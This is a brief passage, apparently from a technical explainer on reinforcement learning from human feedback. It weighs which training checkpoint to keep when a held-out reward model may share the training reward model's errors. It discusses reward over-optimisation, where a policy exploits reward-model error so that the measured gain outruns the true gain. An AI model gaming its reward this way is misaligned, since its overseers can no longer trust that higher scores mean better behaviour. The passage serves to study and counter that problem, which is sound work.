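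Checkpoint 5 is then probably the better choice. The second reward model's score may have peaked too late because the model shares some of the training reward's error. If it shares a tenth of that error, a shift like the one in the earlier example would put the true peak near a KL distance of 10, which is closer to checkpoint 5 than to checkpoint 6. If it shares none and checkpoint 6 is the best, choosing checkpoint 5 gives up only about 2% of the gain.
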